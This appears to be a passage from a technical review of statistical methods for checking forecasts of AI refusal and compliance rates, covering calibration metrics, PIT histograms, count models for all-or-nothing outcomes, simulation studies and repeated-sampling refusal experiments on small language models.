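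The last row describes a predictor that forecasts 0.93 for the low group and 0.03 for the high group. Its forecasts are far off, but its resolution is as high as the informed predictor's, because resolution depends on the frequencies in each group and not on the forecasts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that resolution is the variance of the forecasts after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the frequency observed for it. Recalibration can therefore fix poor reliability in a predictor with high resolution, but it can't add resolution to a predictor that has none.

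*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) scores forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days. A leading European forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always forecasting the average frequency of rain. A reference forecast called extended probabilistic climatology scored 0.234. The European system had higher resolution than the reference forecast (0.044 against 0.032) but scored worse because of a reliability penalty of 0.066. Without that penalty it would have scored 0.200, although this figure is optimistic because it comes from recalibrating on the same 86 days.

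The uncertainty term also makes raw Brier scores hard to compare across sets of prompts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older language models on forecasting events from the question alone. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast of the average frequency scored 0.216, only 0.024 to 0.033 worse, and it beat the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B. If a target model complies in only 3% of responses, a constant forecast of 0.03 scores 0.029, which looks far better than any of the Claude scores even though the forecast contains no information about individual prompts.

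### What bins hide near zero and one

When behaviour is all or nothing, most good forecasts fall in the outermost bins, where a wide bin can hide large relative errors. Suppose the low group in the running example consists of two halves, with compliance rates of 1% and 5%, and a predictor forecasts each half's rate for the other. Both forecasts fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 3%. If the predictor's other forecasts are right, its measured ECE is zero, but its true value is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. The difference matters when estimating which requests the model will comply with at least once in ten tries, because the chance is about 10% for the 1% half and 40% for the 5% half, and the predictor's forecasts reverse the two.

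Kumar and colleagues prove that averaging within bins can never raise the measured calibration error and can greatly lower it. For any choice of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated the error of a recalibrated image classifier at about 0.02 with 15 bins, then found with finer bins that it was at least twice as high.

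One remedy is to give each bin the same number of forecasts, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes, so that the bins are narrowest where the forecasts are densest. Using ten such bins would detect 0.024 of the mixed-up predictor's calibration error of 0.028. Adding more bins of equal width works less well. In an example in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), this leaves half the bins empty and two others with a single case each.

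Sparse bins cause the opposite error. If a bin holds ten responses with a true compliance rate of 50%, chance alone puts the observed frequency an average of 12 percentage points from the true rate. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that binned ECE can overestimate the true error for this reason, and that bins with equal numbers of forecasts are generally less biased. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of forecasts in each.

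Binning also makes the three-term Brier formula inexact unless all the forecasts in each bin are the same. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the discrepancy is the variance of the forecasts within bins minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. For the mixed-up predictor, the terms add up to 0.0008 less than the actual score, and this discrepancy is the only sign of its error.

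Reliability diagrams, like ECE, depend on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for one of the rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different pictures. Their alternative doesn't require the evaluator to choose bins. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. An algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and averages neighbours whose frequencies are in the wrong order, repeating until all the frequencies are in order. Applied to the mixed-up predictor, it would merge the two halves into a flat line at 3%. The diagram would show that forecasts of 1% and 5% don't separate the prompts, but not that the forecasts are backwards.

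### The probability integral transform

Reliability diagrams check forecasts of yes-or-no events. To check forecasts of counts, an evaluator can draw one diagram for each cumulative question (is the count zero, is it at most one, and so on). *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for ordered outcomes. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) combines these checks in one picture.

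For an outcome on a continuous scale, the probability integral transform (PIT) uses the predictor's cumulative distribution F, which gives the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below a given value. Each case's PIT value is F evaluated at the outcome that occurred. It lies between 0 and 1 and shows where the outcome fell within its own forecast, so 0.5 means the outcome was the forecast's median. If the forecasts are right, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point, 20% below its 20% point, and so on, which makes a histogram of the PIT values flat.

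According to Bosse and colleagues, a U shape means too many outcomes land in the tails of the forecasts, so the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope usually means they are biased in one direction.

Counts need an adjustment because F moves in jumps. The two-group predictor gives zero compliances a probability of 0.516, so every prompt with a count of zero has a PIT value of exactly 0.516 and no prompt can have a lower one. The histogram has a large spike even though the forecast is right. The usual solution is to draw a random value between the bottom and the top of the jump:

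u = F(y − 1) + v[F(y) − F(y − 1)],

where y is the count and v is a random number between 0 and 1. A count of zero then gives a value anywhere from 0 to 0.516, a count of ten gives one from 0.855 to 1, and the two-group predictor's histogram is flat, as it should be.

Random draws make the histogram slightly different each time. A non-random version avoids this by spreading each prompt's weight evenly over its jump. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026), a study of reported violence in Medellín, used this version to check its model of neighbourhood counts.

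The uniform predictor fails this check badly. A count of zero gives it a PIT value below 0.028, and a count of ten gives a value within 0.00001 of 1. In a histogram with ten bars, 61% of the values are in the first bar, 30% are in the last, and only 9% are in the eight between them, which would hold 80% if the forecasts were calibrated. This U shape shows that the forecasts put too little probability at the ends of the range, but it doesn't show what the correct forecasts would be.

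Like the scores, this check can't reveal a problem with the uniform predictor from single responses. It spreads refusals evenly from 0 to 0.7 and compliances evenly from 0.7 to 1, so the histogram is flat.

Smaller errors than the uniform predictor's can depend on the number of bars. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, measures miscalibration by ε, the area between the true PIT distribution and a flat one. With too few bars, ups and downs cancel within each bar, and with too many, each bar has too few cases. For n cases, the largest number of bars that still allows a reliable test is roughly

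n²ε⁴ / 8z²,

where z is 1.645 if the rates of false alarms and missed errors may add up to 10%. In an example with 5,000 cases and an ε of 0.127, Kipnis gets 303 bars. With 1,000 prompts the same formula gives only 12, so a modest refusal test can detect only broad patterns of error. The uniform predictor's ε is at least 1.4, out of a maximum of 2, and almost any histogram would show it.

### Checking the two ends directly

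A *posterior predictive check* compares real data with data simulated from a fitted model. The analyst fits the model, simulates many new datasets from it, and calculates the same summary for each simulated dataset and for the real one. If the real value is far out in the tail of the simulated ones, the model has missed something. ("Posterior" is the Bayesian term for what the analyst believes about the model's parameters after seeing the data.)

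The result of a calibration check depends on the summary statistic used. For all-or-nothing behaviour, the natural statistics are the number of prompts with no compliant responses and the number with only compliant responses. The table gives their expected values for 1,000 prompts with ten responses each. The last column gives the values under a beta-binomial model with the correct mean and variance of compliance rates.

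| Summary | True pattern | Uniform | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compliant responses | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Prompts with none in ten | 516 | 28 | 584 |
| Prompts with ten in ten | 145 | 0 | 195 |

All of these models pass a check on the mean. A binomial model with one shared rate can hardly fail it, because fitting the model sets its rate close to the average in the data. If the target model had complied 3,132 times instead of 3,000, the binomial model would have predicted about 3,132. Säilynoja and colleagues make the same point when they call bar charts of predicted and observed totals "almost always useless" for yes-or-no data.

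The number of prompts with no compliances shows that the uniform predictor fits poorly, since its simulated datasets would rarely have more than 40 such prompts and the observed number is 516. It also shows that the beta-binomial model fits poorly, even though that model would pass checks on the mean and variance. The beta-binomial model's simulated datasets would average about 584 such prompts, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the observed number is more than four standard deviations away. The beta distribution puts too many rates very close to 0% and 100%, whereas the real rates are near 3% and 93%.

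Säilynoja and colleagues recommend viewing the whole range of counts in a *rootogram*, which plots the observed and predicted frequency of each count on a square-root scale so that rare counts remain visible. They advise against smoothed curves when neighbouring counts have very different probabilities, because smoothing blurs a spike at zero.

A predictor can match the totals and still give miscalibrated forecasts. For example, it might state a 90% chance that a prompt is in the low group for a randomly chosen half of the prompts and a 50% chance for the rest. These average to the correct 70%, so its predicted totals for every count are exactly right and its rootogram looks perfect. But its forecasts for single responses are 0.12 and 0.48, while the true frequency is 0.30 in both cases. A reliability diagram would show this error, and so would a PIT histogram, whose last tenth would hold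 18% of the values instead of 10%.

Säilynoja and colleagues show a similar contrast with real data on cockroaches in city apartments. They compared a model that gives every apartment the same chance of having roaches with one that uses information about each apartment. Bar charts of the totals showed no obvious problem with either model. Reliability diagrams showed that the constant model was calibrated but didn't distinguish between apartments. The second model did distinguish between them, but it was underconfident about apartments with no roaches. A version with an extra component for zeros was better calibrated and separated the apartments better.

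### Leaving out one observation at a time

These checks are too lenient if they use the same data to fit a model and to judge it. Each observation shifts the fitted model toward itself, so its PIT value tends to be too close to 0.5. The standard solution is to forecast each observation from a model fitted to all the others. If every prompt contributes a single count, leaving out that count removes all direct evidence about the prompt. The forecast then depends on the other prompts, so the check tests how well the model describes the spread of rates across prompts.

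This solution makes the PIT values dependent, because any two of the fits share almost all their data. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that the correlation between two values shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations n grows. The correlation still matters when a model has many effective parameters relative to the amount of data, as a model with a separate rate for every prompt may. Standard tests of flatness assume independence, so they reject models too rarely. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests in most applied work because PIT values are often correlated, while Tesso and Vehtari try to make such tests usable.

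They propose three tests, each of which calculates many separate p-values and then combines them:

- POT-C sorts the n PIT values. If the distribution is flat, the i-th smallest value should follow a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, and the test checks each value against it.
- PRIT-C counts how many values fall below each of a series of thresholds and compares the counts with a binomial distribution. It is meant for PIT values calculated from ranks.
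- PIET-C converts each value to the scale of some other continuous distribution and checks whether it is too far out in the tails.

To combine the p-values, the tests convert each one to tan[(0.5 − p)π] and take the average. Very small p-values become very large numbers that dominate the average. The average is then about equally likely to be extreme whether or not the p-values are correlated, so the tests can be used without knowing how the PIT values depend on each other.

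Tesso and Vehtari first measured false alarms by fitting a suitable model to simulated continuous data, 5,000 times in each of six settings. A test at the 5% level should reject such a model 5% of the time. PIET-C rejected it 4.7% to 5.2% of the time, POT-C 0.4% to 6.8%, and PRIT-C 0.1% to 4.2%. POT-C and PRIT-C rejected least often when the model was complex relative to the amount of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test that assumes independence, never rejected more than 0.2% of the time. Another method, which combines ordinary tests over many draws of the model's parameters, rejected too often, 6.3% to 10.7% of the time.

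The next simulations measured *power*, the chance of detecting a wrong model. In the one closest to refusal counts, the data came from a beta-binomial distribution and the fitted model was binomial. Tesso and Vehtari used 50 groups with five counts each and varied the overdispersion over sets of 5,000 simulations. POT-C and PRIT-C generally detected the misfit more often than the rival method. PIET-C did about as well as the rival, probably because the random draws that counts require reduced its power somewhat. Tesso and Vehtari plot these detection rates as curves without stating percentages, so the result is better evidence for the ranking of the tests than for how many prompts an evaluator would need.

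The binomial model in this simulation gave each group its own rate but missed extra variation among counts from the same group. Such variation might occur if a target model's compliance rate for one prompt changed between batches of responses. This error is subtler than using a single rate for all prompts, as the uniform predictor does. The simulation didn't test a different error, getting the shape of the spread between prompts wrong.

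Another simulation imitated a clinical trial in which 128 people reported the number of days they had used cannabis in the previous 28. The fitted binomial model was again too narrow for the beta-binomial data. POT-C and PRIT-C had slightly more power than the rival method, and PIET-C had clearly less. Tesso and Vehtari recommend POT-C as the default and PIET-C for problems in the tails. With continuous data, all the tests were poor at detecting the opposite error, a model whose tails are too heavy, and the power of the new tests fell to zero in some cases. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is not too wide.

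### Calibration and sharpness

The two-group and informed predictors both have flat PIT histograms and predict the right number of prompts at each end. Calibration checks on the whole set therefore can't detect the informed predictor's advantage, although the log score does. Bosse and colleagues add that even some clearly miscalibrated forecasters have flat PIT histograms.

Forecasters therefore aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. *Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of what happens. Measuring it by width is misleading for bimodal outcomes. The two-group predictor's forecast has a standard deviation of 4.2 responses, against 1.4 for the uniform predictor, so it looks much vaguer even though it nearly rules out the middle counts. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes a measure that ignores which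 outcomes the probability falls on. It sorts the probabilities by size and runs from 0, when all outcomes are equally likely, to 1, when one outcome is certain. On this measure the uniform predictor gets 0.63, the two-group predictor 0.78 and the informed predictor an average of 0.92.

But the certain predictor gets a perfect 1, so judging predictors by sharpness alone rewards overconfidence. A proper score accounts for both sharpness and calibration, so evaluators use one to rank predictors and use calibration checks to find out what is wrong with them. The checks can also reveal an error that has little effect on a particular score. On single responses, the certain predictor's Brier score of 0.042 is almost as good as the informed predictor's 0.040. But with ten responses per prompt, 15% of the certain predictor's PIT values are exactly 0 and 18% are exactly 1, because it assigned zero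 probability to counts that occurred.

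## Simulation studies: which models recover outcomes at both ends

In the running example, a beta-binomial model with the correct mean and variance still predicts too many prompts with zero or ten compliances. Other models might do better, but real data are poorly suited to choosing between them because nobody knows the true compliance rates. In a simulation, researchers choose the true process, generate data from it, fit several models and compare the estimates with the truth.

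### Models of counts

A count model describes how many of a prompt's n responses comply. The *binomial* model gives every prompt the same rate θ. Its counts have a single peak near nθ, so this model can't fit a set with many prompts at both ends. The uniform predictor is a binomial model with θ = 0.3.

The *beta-binomial* model draws each prompt's rate from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Averaging the binomial formula over the possible rates gives the probability of k compliances:

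P(k) = C(n, k) B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k compliances among n responses, and B(a, b) is the integral of θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. The mean rate is μ = a/(a + b) and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1), so the rates are widely spread when a + b is small. If a and b are both above 1, the rates have one peak between 0 and 1. If only one of them is below 1, the rates cluster at one end. If both are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. The running example's mean and variance give a = 0.07 and b = 0.16, which is a very deep U.

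The running example has peaks at 0.03 and 0.93, but a single beta distribution can't have two peaks strictly between 0 and 1. A *mixture of betas* can, because it draws a prompt's rate from one beta distribution with probability w and from another with probability 1 − w. The two-group predictor is the extreme case in which each beta shrinks to a single rate. A mixture of two betas has five parameters, though, and n responses per prompt determine only the first n moments of the rates, so an evaluator needs at least five responses per prompt to estimate all five parameters.

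Vila, Alfaia and colleagues (2021) add in *A Model for Bimodal Rates and Proportions* that mixtures may have identifiability problems, in which quite different parameter values fit the data about equally well. They propose multiplying a single beta density by ρ + (1 − δx)². This factor is smallest at x = 1/δ, so the model can produce a dip between two peaks with only four parameters.

The *logit-normal hierarchical model* draws each prompt's log-odds, ln[θ/(1 − θ)], from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then draws the count from a binomial with that prompt's θ. When m is 0, the distribution of rates has one peak, at 50%, if σ is below about 1.4, and two peaks if σ is higher. The peaks are never at exactly 0% or 100%, because the density falls to zero there.

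The logit-normal model does little better than a U-shaped beta on the running example. With m = −4.6 and σ = 8.5, it matches the mean and variance of the rates, but it predicts that about 580 prompts in 1,000 will have no compliances and 195 will have ten. The beta-binomial model predicts 584 and 195, and the correct numbers are 516 and 145. Both models spread the rates smoothly over the whole range, while the true rates form two tight groups.

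### Models of observed proportions

Other models describe the fraction r/n and ignore the count behind it. A beta distribution, the obvious candidate for the fractions, fails on all-or-nothing data. Kosmidis and Zeileis (2025), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses*, explain that its density at exactly 0 or 1 is zero or infinite, depending on the parameters. A single prompt with no compliances therefore breaks the usual fitting method.

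A popular workaround moves every fraction y slightly toward 0.5, to [y(N − 1) + 0.5]/N for N observations. Kosmidis and Zeileis varied the size of this shift when analysing reading scores from 44 children, 13 of whom had perfect scores. Depending on the size of the shift, the evidence that the relationship between IQ and reading scores differed between children with and without dyslexia ranged from weak to strong.

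The *zero-and-one-inflated beta* model gives the two ends their own probabilities. *Inflated Beta Distributions* (Ospina and Ferrari, 2007) describes one version, in which a fraction is exactly 0 with probability p₀, exactly 1 with probability p₁, and otherwise follows a beta distribution with mean μ. The overall mean is p₁ + (1 − p₀ − p₁)μ. The model allows spikes of any size at the ends and any beta shape between them. To predict the fractions from features of the prompts, such as their topic, analysts usually fit a separate regression for each of the three parts.

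*Ordered beta regression*, which Kubinec (2022) proposed in *Ordered Beta Regression*, uses one regression for everything. A weighted sum of the features gives each prompt a score η, and two cut points, k₁ < k₂, turn the score into probabilities:

P(exactly 0) = 1 − g(η − k₁)

P(in between) = g(η − k₁) − g(η − k₂)

P(exactly 1) = g(η − k₂)

Here g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and outcomes strictly between 0 and 1 follow a beta distribution with mean g(η). A narrower gap between the cut points makes outcomes more all-or-nothing. For a prompt with η = 0, cut points of −3 and 2 give a 5% chance of exactly 0, 12% of exactly 1 and 83% of something in between. Cut points of −0.1 and 0.1 give 47.5% at each end and only 5% in between.

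Without features, the two models are equivalent, since both can produce any two spikes and any beta distribution between them. With features, ordered beta regression is more restrictive, because a feature that makes a fraction of exactly 1 more likely must make a fraction of exactly 0 less likely. In the inflated model, one feature can raise both probabilities. Clearer wording might do this if it made a target model refuse some requests more consistently and comply with others more consistently. However, the inflated model needs thirty slopes for ten features, while ordered beta regression needs ten. The inflated model can also produce odd results. In data on the spread of voting rights in Europe, Kubinec found that it linked rising GDP to higher chances of both no suffrage and full suffrage.

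### Zeros that more sampling would remove

A spike at zero in the observed fractions can come entirely from small samples. In the running example, 516 of 1,000 prompts get no compliant responses out of ten, but only about 33 would get none out of 100. The number that get compliance in every response would fall from 145 to fewer than one. An inflated beta model fitted to the ten-response data would represent both spikes as permanent features of the target model's behaviour.

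Models of fractions also treat zero compliances in ten responses and zero in 1,000 as the same observation, although the second is much stronger evidence of a low rate. Ospina and Ferrari mention a binomial count model with logit-normal rates as an alternative, but their data didn't include the number of trials behind each fraction. Refusal evaluations record that number, so a count model is usually the better choice.

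Some prompts may still have a rate of exactly zero, or so close to it that the difference never matters. A count model can allow for them with an extra parameter π, the share of prompts that never comply:

P(0) = π + (1 − π) × P(0 for the other prompts).

A thousand refusals in a row are enough to distinguish a prompt the model always refuses from one it complies with 3% of the time, but they can't rule out a compliance rate of one in a million.

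Ecologists have a similar problem when a plant is missing from a plot of land, because the plot may be unsuitable or the plant may be absent by chance. Tang, Frye and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling*, built a model of plant cover that includes both kinds of zero and compared it with two simpler ones. In a *hurdle* model, all zeros come from a separate yes-or-no process, while in a *censored* model they all come from the low end of the scale that also produces the positive values.

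The researchers generated data with both kinds of zero, fitted all three models and predicted new observations. They repeated this 50 times for each of nine combinations of zeros and scored the predictions on three measures. Their R squared is the average predicted probability of a positive value among the positive cases, minus the average among the zeros. AUC is the chance that a positive case gets a higher predicted probability than a zero. They calculated the third measure, CRPS, only for the positive cases, and lower values are better.

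| Zeros in the data | Model | R squared | AUC | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% unsuitable, 9% chance | Hurdle | 0.046 | 0.600 | 0.151 |
| | Censored | 0.025 | 0.594 | 0.191 |
| | Both kinds | 0.051 | 0.647 | 0.086 |
| 13% unsuitable, 37% chance | Hurdle | 0.003 | 0.560 | 0.145 |
| | Censored | 0.193 | 0.752 | 0.096 |
| | Both kinds | 0.198 | 0.753 | 0.087 |

The model with both kinds of zero performed best in 26 of the 27 comparisons in the full results. When most zeros came from unsuitable plots, the hurdle model nearly matched it on R squared but had a much worse CRPS. The censored model was close on all three measures when most zeros came from chance. The model with both kinds of zero also did about as well as the simpler models in most cases where one of them had generated the data.

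These results are weaker evidence about the ends of the range than they seem. Leaving the zeros out of the CRPS selects cases by their outcome, which can favour a model that gives zero too little probability. None of the three measures directly checks whether a model predicts the right number of zeros, and the study doesn't cover spikes at one. Tang and colleagues also had to use a strong prior for how common unsuitable plots were, because it is hardly possible to tell the two kinds of zero apart with one observation per plot. In the simulations they centred this prior on the true value, which nobody would know in practice. Evaluators of AI models have less of this problem because they can sample the same prompt again.

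### Ordered beta regression and its rivals

Kubinec's simulation, which covers both ends, used 10,000 datasets of 100 to 4,000 observations, all generated by ordered beta regression. The number of features (1 to 15), their effects, the cut points and the spread of the beta part varied at random. Kubinec fitted six models to each dataset, including *fractional logit*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the mean as if each fraction were a yes-or-no outcome.

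The table gives median results. Log density is the total log probability or density that a model gives to observations left out of the fitting, so higher is better. Coverage is how often a 90% interval for a feature's effect on the mean contained the true effect. The last column shows how often the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

| Model | Root mean squared error | Log density | Coverage | Wrong sign |
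|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered beta | 0.157 | 1,280 | 75.6% | 0.6% |
| Zero-and-one-inflated beta | 0.192 | 861 | 74.0% | 1.6% |
| Fractional logit | 0.158 | −294 | 65.9% | 0.9% |
| Linear regression | 0.277 | −222 | 67.9% | 1.7% |
| Beta, fractions moved inward | 0.287 | – | 12.0% | 25.6% |
| Beta, zeros and ones dropped | 0.081 | – | 20.9% | 25.4% |

Ranking the models by root mean squared error alone would select the one in the last row, even though it gets the direction of an effect wrong a quarter of the time. Its error is by far the lowest, presumably because it doesn't have to predict any zeros or ones.

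Fractional logit and ordered beta regression tie on root mean squared error but are far apart on log density. Part of that gap may be an artefact, so the pair is not a clear example of equal mean accuracy with unequal distributional fit. Ordered beta regression gives an exact zero a probability and linear regression gives it a density, so their values are on different scales. Kosmidis and Zeileis compare log-likelihoods only between models that both put probability on exactly 0 and 1. Kubinec also acknowledges that fractional logit isn't a full probability distribution. The fair comparison in this column is between the ordered and inflated models, and the ordered model is better on both error and log density.

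The inflated model can reproduce the spikes in the data, but it performs worse than the ordered model because it estimates about twice as many effective parameters (28 against 14), and its estimates of effects have about ten times the variance. The differences between the models shrink above 1,000 observations. *Appendix to Ordered Beta Regression* (Kubinec, 2020) reports a second simulation with fixed parameters, in which the inflated model's estimates had slightly less variance than the ordered model's but were less than half the correct size.

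Kosmidis and Zeileis provide a clearer example of models that give similar estimates of the mean but different estimates at the ends, although it uses real data rather than simulations. In an economics experiment, school students chose what share of their tokens to invest in a lottery with a positive expected return. The table shows four models' estimates for older male students who played alone.

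| | Mean share invested | Chance of investing over 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.482 | 0.087 |
| Linear regression | 0.461 | 0.023 |
| Censored normal | 0.470 | 0.075 |
| Beta, fractions moved inward | 0.492 | 0.125 |
| Extended-support beta | 0.471 | 0.072 |

The models' estimated means differ by about three percentage points, but their estimates of the chance of investing nearly everything differ by more than a factor of five. The two models that assign positive probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1 estimate that chance most accurately. The *censored normal* model draws from a normal distribution and changes any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The *extended-support beta* model, which Kosmidis and Zeileis propose, does the same with a beta distribution stretched beyond 0 and 1.

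They also compared these two models on simulated data, with 500 observations per dataset and 100 datasets per setting. The extended-support beta had an equal or better CRPS in most settings, as expected, since a closely related model generated the data. But the two models performed similarly when most outcomes were at 0 or 1, because the shape of the curve between those values matters little when few outcomes fall there.

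In the lottery data, separate regressions for each end also gave some infinite estimates, because the features perfectly separated some of the outcomes. The same would happen in a refusal study if the target model refused every prompt on some topic. A prior that favours moderate effects keeps the estimates finite, but they then depend partly on the prior.

### When the fitting itself fails

Pilditch (2026) compared the beta-binomial and logit-normal models in *Knowing When to Stop* because a model that can describe the data is of little use if the software can't fit it reliably. Pilditch works at the UK's AI Security Institute and was developing software that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. The software has to refit its model repeatedly during a run, with nobody checking each fit.

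Each simulated evaluation had 20, 50 or 100 items with ten responses per item. The items' success rates came from a beta distribution with a + b = 10 and one of nine means: 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 or 1. Pilditch ran each of the 27 combinations 25 times. Drawing the rates from a beta distribution gave the beta-binomial model an advantage.

The two models estimated the mean success rate about equally well. For true means from 0.1 to 0.9, both had an average error of 0.022 and intervals 0.070 wide. They differed in how reliably the software could fit them. The software draws plausible parameter values at random in a chain, with each draw starting from the last, so neighbouring draws can be nearly identical. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. Each fit kept 4,000 draws. When the true rate was exactly 0 or 1, the beta-binomial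 model's effective sample size fell as low as 7, while the logit-normal model's stayed above 4,600. (It can exceed the number of draws if successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the average.) The beta-binomial fits also produced 73,646 warnings that a chain had gone wrong, compared with 8 for the logit-normal fits.

Pilditch blames the parameter that controls the spread, a + b, which sparse or extreme data barely constrain. This is a good reason to prefer the logit-normal model in automated software, but it isn't evidence that real compliance rates follow a logit-normal distribution. An evaluator with a single dataset could also fit the two beta-binomial parameters by maximum likelihood, which needs no chain, though a set of prompts with no compliances would still contain almost no information about a + b.

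Both models' 94% intervals contained the true mean only about 80% of the time for means from 0.1 to 0.9. Pilditch attributes this partly to the indirect way the models estimate the population mean, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. The intervals describe the average rate of the items in the test, but the true mean in the simulation is that of the population the items came from. With a + b = 10 and ten responses per item, chance differences between items add as much variance as chance differences between responses to the same item. An interval that omits the variance between items therefore leaves out half the total, and should contain the true mean about 82% of the time. When the true rate was exactly 0 or 1, the intervals never contained it, because neither model allows those values.

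The simulation also provides little evidence about all-or-nothing behaviour. A beta distribution is U-shaped only if a and b are both below 1, which is impossible when they add up to 10, as they do in this simulation. The running example needs a total of about 0.23. At a mean of 0.05, the simulated rates pile up only near zero. The logit-normal software also keeps every rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability. This hardly matters with ten responses per prompt, but over 10,000 responses the lower limit implies about 25 compliances for a prompt with which the model may never comply.

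### What known truth can settle

Simulations can measure bias, coverage and fitting failures because the researchers know the correct answer. They can also show how much data a model needs. But the model that performs best is often the one that generated the data, as in Kubinec's simulation and the main comparison by Tang and colleagues. Such a result shows that the model works when its assumptions hold, and how badly the others do on the same data. Pilditch's design is a harder test of the logit-normal model because the data came from the competing model.

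The results depend as much on which simulated datasets are included as on the process that generates them. Kubinec discarded datasets with fewer than five zeros, five ones or five values in between, since the inflated model is hard to fit to them. A strongly all-or-nothing target model could easily produce such a dataset from a small set of prompts. None of these simulations can show whether real compliance rates form two tight groups, a smooth U or something else, because that requires repeatedly sampling real models.

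### When only the mean is wanted

An expected total depends only on the average rate, so an evaluator who needs only the total can average the prompts' compliance fractions. The spread of those fractions gives a standard error without any assumption about beta distributions or cut points.

Simulations also suggest that the mean is much easier to estimate than the shape of the distribution. Ospina and Ferrari generated 5,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes from a beta distribution with a spike at zero. With 20 observations, the average estimate of the mean was about 3% too low, while the average estimate of a + b, which controls the shape between the ends, was 48% too high. With 100 observations, the average estimate of the mean was within 1%, but that of a + b was still 7% too high.

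A simpler model can score better than the true one when the data contain too little information. Tang and colleagues extended their model so that neighbouring plots could resemble each other, then generated data from the extended version. When more than 70% of the observations were zeros, the original model had a better ranked score over all outcomes, including zeros, than the extended one.

If the mean depends on features of the prompts, fractional logit is a reasonable choice. In Kubinec's simulation it predicted as accurately as the true model and rarely got the sign of an effect wrong. Its intervals were less reliable, so an evaluator who uses it to claim that a feature changes refusal rates should check the intervals another way, such as by refitting the model to random resamples of the prompts.

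## Repeated-sampling experiments: how all-or-nothing refusal is

The running example assumes that a target model complies with some prompts 3% of the time and with the rest 93% of the time. Checking whether real compliance rates look like this requires sending each prompt many times and counting how often the model complies. Researchers have done this with harmful requests, biology questions and simulated office work. In the refusal studies, most prompts have compliance rates near 0% or 100%, but sometimes nearly all of them are near the same end, so the distribution has one peak instead of two.

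### Harmful requests to small models

Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and gave them to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses.

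The study's main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of prompts whose 20 responses did not all get the same label (refuse, partial or comply). It was 18.4% for Gemma and between 26% and 28% for the other three models. Most prompts that flipped still had a clear majority label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label, which was true of 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model.

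Flip rates are hard to compare between studies because they rise with the number of responses per prompt. A prompt with a 5% compliance rate produces both refusals and compliances in 23% of batches of five responses, but in 64% of batches of twenty. The number of compliances per prompt is more informative, and Larsen's totals are enough to reconstruct it roughly. If partial answers count as refusals, the model complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs. The responses were mixed in 11.4% of all pairs, or about 400, which leaves about 55 in which the model complied every time.

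| Compliances in 20 responses | Share of prompt–model pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 1 to 4, or 16 to 19 | 7% |
| 5 to 15 | 5% |
| All 20 | 2% |

The average compliance rate was about 6%. If every pair had that rate, only 28% of them would have had no compliances in 20 responses, so a uniform predictor would be badly wrong here too. About 95% of the pairs had rates of at most 20% or at least 80%, but the distribution has hardly any second peak. It has a tall peak at zero and a long, thin tail, like a beta distribution with only one parameter below 1. This is probably largely because all the prompts came from collections of requests that models are supposed to refuse.

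Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time. The unstable copyright requests make up about 11% of the whole set, which is roughly the total unstable share, so most of the unstable prompts must be about copyright. Larsen suggests that training sets a clear boundary for self-harm but not for copyright.

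A predictor could use such patterns to decide which prompts need a mid-range forecast. A simple model that used only surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive words, scored an unstable prompt higher than a stable one 73% of the time.

### What temperature and judges add

Some of this variation comes from how Larsen ran the test. The table shows flip rates among the five responses at each temperature.

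| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

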